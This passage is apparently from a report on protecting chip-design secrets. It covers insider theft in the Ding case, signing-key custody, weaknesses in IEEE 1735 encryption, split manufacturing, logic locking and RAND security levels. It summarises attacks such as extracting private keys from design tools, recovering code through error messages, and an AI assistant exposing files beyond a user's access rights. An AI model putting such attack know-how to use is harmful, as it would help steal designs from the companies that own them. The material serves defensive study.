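Companies look for theft mainly with data-loss prevention software, which checks for confidential content leaving the network, and behaviour monitoring, which compares each person's activity with their usual pattern. Ding evaded content matching by turning text into new PDF files. Behaviour monitoring might catch this but produces many false alarms.

Suppose that 5 of a company's 10,000 engineers are stealing files. In a given month, the monitoring software flags 80 percent of the thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. Investigators would receive 4 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. They can narrow the list by looking first at people who have just resigned or have opened files unrelated to their work. The common mistake is to accept an employee's explanation for one incident without checking their earlier activity.

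Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant that can search a company's code may show a user material from compartments he is not allowed to enter, which is a newer problem. A chip company can prevent this by giving the assistant only the user's access rights, though the assistant will then be less helpful with faults that involve several blocks.

### Managing departures

When an engineer resigns, the company can cut off his access at once, let him spend his last weeks handing over his work, or compromise by removing access to only the most valuable files. It should also ask where he is going, collect his devices and remind him in writing of his duties. In California, where many chip designers work, the law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements.

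Reviews of a departing employee's recent activity often do not go back far enough. Ding's main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last 90 days would have found only the files he uploaded in December 2023. Keeping logs for several years costs little compared with designing a chip.

### Keeping signing keys in dedicated hardware

A company can create its private keys inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs code without revealing the key. Developers send the module firmware and get back a signature. Clevo and MSI, whose laptop and board keys leaked, had evidently kept them as ordinary files, which anyone with a copy can use.

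A hardware security module does not stop an intruder who takes over a computer that is allowed to request signatures, since he can have his own code signed without stealing the key. A company can divide the power to sign with its master key among five people and require any three to act together. No single employee could then sign with it, and the company could still sign if two were ill. This slows releases, so engineers sometimes create a test key instead. PKfail showed the danger of shipping products with a test key. The company should also plan for a leak before it manufactures the chip, because it cannot add spare key fingerprints to the fuse design afterwards.

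### Handing files to suppliers

The designer has less control once a file reaches another firm, so it should send each supplier only what that supplier needs. The foundry needs the layout but not the RTL. A tool vendor investigating a fault in its software can often work from a small artificial circuit that triggers the same fault. A server assembler can usually install compiled, signed firmware without the source code, although firms that adapt the firmware need some of the source code. Preparing these reduced versions takes engineers' time, and a busy team may send the complete archive instead.

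Vendors of IP blocks have the opposite problem, because they sell code that they don't want their customers to read. A standard called IEEE 1735, which all the major design-tool vendors support, lets a vendor encrypt a block and still allow the customer's tools to process it:

1. The vendor encrypts the code with a key made for that block.
2. It encrypts the block's key separately for each design tool that the customer might use.
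3. The customer's tool uses a private key built into the software to recover the block's key, and then the code.

Chhotaray, Nahiyan and colleagues (2017), in *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice*, found mistakes that in the worst cases let an attacker recover the whole block. In one attack, the attacker repeatedly changes the encrypted file, feeds it to the design tool and works out the code from the tool's error messages. The CERT Coordination Center confirmed in *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) that an attacker could recover the code without the key. According to FICS Research, a security institute at the University of Florida, the American authorities contacted companies including AMD, Intel, Samsung and Synopsys about the flaws.

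Speith, Schweins and colleagues (2021), in *How Not to Protect Your IP*, then showed that better encryption would not be enough. They extracted every private key from six vendors' tools. Intel's and Cadence's took about an hour each, and the best protected, from Xilinx, took two weeks. Every copy of a tool contains the same key, and a block usually works with several tools, so an attacker only has to break the weakest one. Even a perfectly hidden key would not fully protect the design, because the tool has to hold the decrypted code in memory while it works. The finished layout also contains the whole circuit in another form.

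The vendors acknowledged the findings and began improving their protections. IEEE (2023) has since replaced the version that Speith and colleagues studied, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, describes the revision as addressing security concerns. But the tools still decrypt blocks on the customer's computer, so the structural weakness probably remains. Vendors could instead run the tools on their own servers for customers to use remotely. Speith and colleagues note that this would not suit military designers, who work on computers with no outside connection, and that customers would still receive the finished layout. They also think most encrypted blocks give their owners little competitive advantage, because the blocks contain well-known interfaces. A state programme that decrypted them would save development time but would not obtain the core of an Nvidia accelerator.

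A designer can mark each supplier's copy so that a leaked file can be traced to its source. If a document has ten places with two equally good wordings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. But two suppliers who compare their copies can find the differences, and someone who retypes the document may remove them. The mark also identifies only the firm that received the copy, which may have been hacked. *ICMarks* (2024) describes a related technique that hides the owner's signature in the arrangement of a chip's cells. This can help prove that a layout is stolen, but it cannot identify the leaker if every copy has the same signature.

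False information can have a similar use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "canary traps", in which an organisation gives different people different false details to see which version leaks. A chip company would have to keep the false details well away from real design work, where one wrong number could ruin a tape-out.

### Hiding the design from the foundry

The foundry still receives the complete layout, and researchers have looked for ways to avoid this. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry adds the upper wiring. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) describes the advanced foundry's view of the chip as a "sea of largely unconnected gates". *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) cautions that the simple version may not be secure enough. Layout software puts connected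 gates close together, so an attacker can guess many of the missing wires.

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, proposed the method, but *Concerted Wire Lifting* (2018) reports that the industry had adopted it less than expected, mainly because of cost. Foundries also do not normally deliver unfinished wafers, which *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021) identifies as a more basic obstacle.

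Designers could instead divide the circuit between two complete chips and stack them, but a chip made on an old process can hold only a small share of the circuit. *Best of Both Worlds* (2018) tested a trusted 180-nanometre process with an untrusted 45-nanometre one, and the same circuit took about 12 times the area on the older process. If both chips must be the same size and a share x of the gates goes on the older one, then 12x = 1 − x, so x is one-thirteenth, or about 8 percent. The paper gives the same limit. The gap between a trusted older process and the one used for a current accelerator would be much wider, so the trusted share would be smaller.

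Logic locking adds gates to a chip so that it works only with a secret key. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) describes the basic method, in which an XOR gate passes a signal unchanged when its key bit is 0 and inverts it when the bit is 1, while an XNOR gate does the reverse. The designer loads the key after manufacture, so the foundry cannot sell working copies. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But an attacker who has the circuit and a working chip can use a logic-solving program to find inputs that rule out many wrong keys at once. Such attacks have exposed weaknesses in many locking schemes. The extra gates also take up area, and anyone who obtains the key may be able to recover the whole design.

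At least one processor, MiG-V, uses logic locking. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) cites work that used MiG-V's locking circuits to extract secret data. No major accelerator is publicly known to use logic locking or split manufacturing. Both would protect against a dishonest foundry, but the thefts from Google, Broadcom and Nvidia did not involve one. Logic locking also doesn't protect RTL that is copied before the designer adds the locks.

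### Industry standards

*Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025) adapts the general security framework of NIST, the American standards agency, to chip factories. Its authors come from companies including IBM, ASML, Applied Materials and Texas Instruments. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing* says the profile is voluntary and supplements existing standards. According to SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, NIST planned a final draft for the third fiscal quarter of 2025, which ended in June, but it then extended the comment period to 30 July, past that deadline.

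SEMI's E187 standard requires equipment makers to use supported operating systems and provide network protection and security logs, and its E188 standard is meant to stop machines from bringing malware into a factory. TSMC helped write E187 after a new tool spread a virus through its factories in 2018. The standards mainly protect production, and they don't stop an engineer with permission to read a process recipe from copying it.

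TSMC also sets security requirements for its suppliers and can make them a condition of business. After the 2023 breach at Kinmax, TSMC said it had immediately stopped exchanging data with the supplier. Suppliers fear being cut off in this way, but the threat may also discourage them from reporting a breach quickly.

### What level of security a chip company needs

RAND's security levels describe protection against particular attackers. Nevo and colleagues defined five levels for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to research ideas, which staff can pass on in a short conversation. A chip company has both kinds of secret. It can keep its RTL on a few servers, but its engineers know the reasons for the design.

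| Level | Meant to stop | Scale of the attack | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, encryption, software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | Formal compartments, behaviour monitoring, no removable storage |
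| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, access only in pairs, searches at exits |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, separate supply chains |

A company would need about level 4 security to protect RTL and master keys against a state. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 level-4 operations a year, so a major accelerator designer should expect to be a target. Level 5 would be necessary only if a state made the design one of its few top priorities. China has less reason to do that while memory and manufacturing limit its chip output. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for level 5, but for AI data centres rather than chip design offices.

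A designer at level 4 would still have to share its layout with a foundry and some of its code with contractors. If a contractor is only at level 2, a state will attack it instead. But most proven thefts required far less than a state's resources. Ding, Peter Kisang Kim and the TSMC engineers were insiders, whom level 3 should stop. Even Chimera, which probably served Chinese interests, entered NXP with leaked account details and guessed passwords. Companies should therefore close these basic gaps before paying for isolated networks and exit searches.

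Small suppliers also face attackers with better AI tools. Evaluations in 2026 generally found that AI models could carry out longer and harder parts of a cyberattack than the year before. These tests often have no defenders responding as they would in a real network, so the results do not show how likely a break-in is to succeed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. A criminal with $10,000 might then be able to attempt what used to take a team with $1 million.

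A maker of cables or cooling parts may have escaped attack until now because its files were not worth a skilled hacker's time. It cannot rely on this if attacks come to require less of that time. The files advertised in the unproven Nvidia claims of 2026 seem to have come from suppliers. Small firms cannot afford level 4, but their customers can reduce the risk by keeping the files on their own servers and letting suppliers view them there.

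### Testing the controls on the Ding case

Ding's theft had many stages, and different controls could have interrupted it.

| Stage | Control | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| He read files on TPUs, GPUs and network cards | Access by compartment | He would have reached fewer files, but still those for his own work |
| He pasted text into Notes on his laptop | Remote workspace that blocks copying | This method would have failed |
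| He uploaded PDF files to a personal account | Block on personal cloud accounts | The uploads from his work laptop would have failed |
| He kept uploading for 49 weeks | Behaviour monitoring | Uncertain, because 1,000 files is only about 20 a week |
| He took roles at Rongshu and Zhisuan | Rule on disclosing outside work | The rule would have failed, because he hid the roles |
| An intern scanned his badge while he was in China | Comparing badge scans with login locations | If he had logged in from China, the two would have conflicted |
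| Google noticed his upload in December 2023 | Immediate check of all his past activity | Google could have found the older files up to 27 days sooner |
| He resigned | Exit review | Google would have found the uploads too late to prevent the copying |

The strongest candidates are the block on personal accounts and the immediate check of past activity, and neither would have slowed other engineers much. The block may have been awkward for Google, because Ding used Google's own cloud service and many employees have legitimate reasons to connect to it. The check mattered because Ding still had his copies. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had signed the statement that he had destroyed them. Locking his work laptop would not have prevented this, because the files were already in his personal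 account, but Google could have gone to the police or a court sooner.

Loose access to files can weaken a trade secret prosecution, because the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret. At Ding's trial, the defence told the jury that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, though the jury still convicted him.

The table covers only the method Ding chose. Even with all these controls in place, he could still have photographed his screen. At ten seconds a page, photographing 14,000 pages would take about 39 hours, but the 105 pages in Reuters' count would take less than 18 minutes. Controls on copying are much better at preventing bulk theft than at protecting a few essential pages. For those pages, the number of people with access matters more.

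### Secrecy, speed and punishment

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against capable attackers and that it was expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the reduced productivity and collaboration. For a chip designer, the main drawback is that products are finished later.

Suppose a project takes 30 months and strict controls on every file slow it by 5 percent, or 1.5 months. If stolen RTL would save a rival 3 months, as in the earlier illustration, and a month's delay hurts the company as much as a month's gain for the rival, the controls are worthwhile only if they prevent a theft that had at least a 50 percent chance of happening. If the company limits them to the most valuable tenth of its files and the delay falls to 0.15 months, a 5 percent chance is enough. A government may want more protection than this, because a theft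 can harm national security without harming the company.

Prosecution is cheaper for the company, but there is little evidence that it deters thieves. Ding received a light sentence of a day less than a year, although Judge Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The larger of two published figures for his fine, in Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, is only $25,000. Taiwan punishes such thefts more severely and strengthened its National Security Act in 2022, but engineers still leaked TSMC's documents to Chen Li-ming between 2023 and 2025. The stricter law evidently did not deter them, though nobody can know how many other engineers it did.

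In a 2013 review of general crime research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. This suggests that monitoring may deter engineers better than longer prison terms. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of conviction, a one-year sentence means an average of 1.2 months in prison, and a ten-year sentence means one year. A thief who moves to a country that will not extradite him faces a much smaller risk of prison.

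Prosecutions can also drive skilled people away. Researchers at Stanford estimated that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent after the Justice Department began in 2018 its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. About two-thirds of those who left moved to China. The estimate covers scientists in many fields, and other causes may explain part of the rise. But if chip engineers react the same way, a campaign meant to protect design files could give China the experienced engineers it needs to use them.
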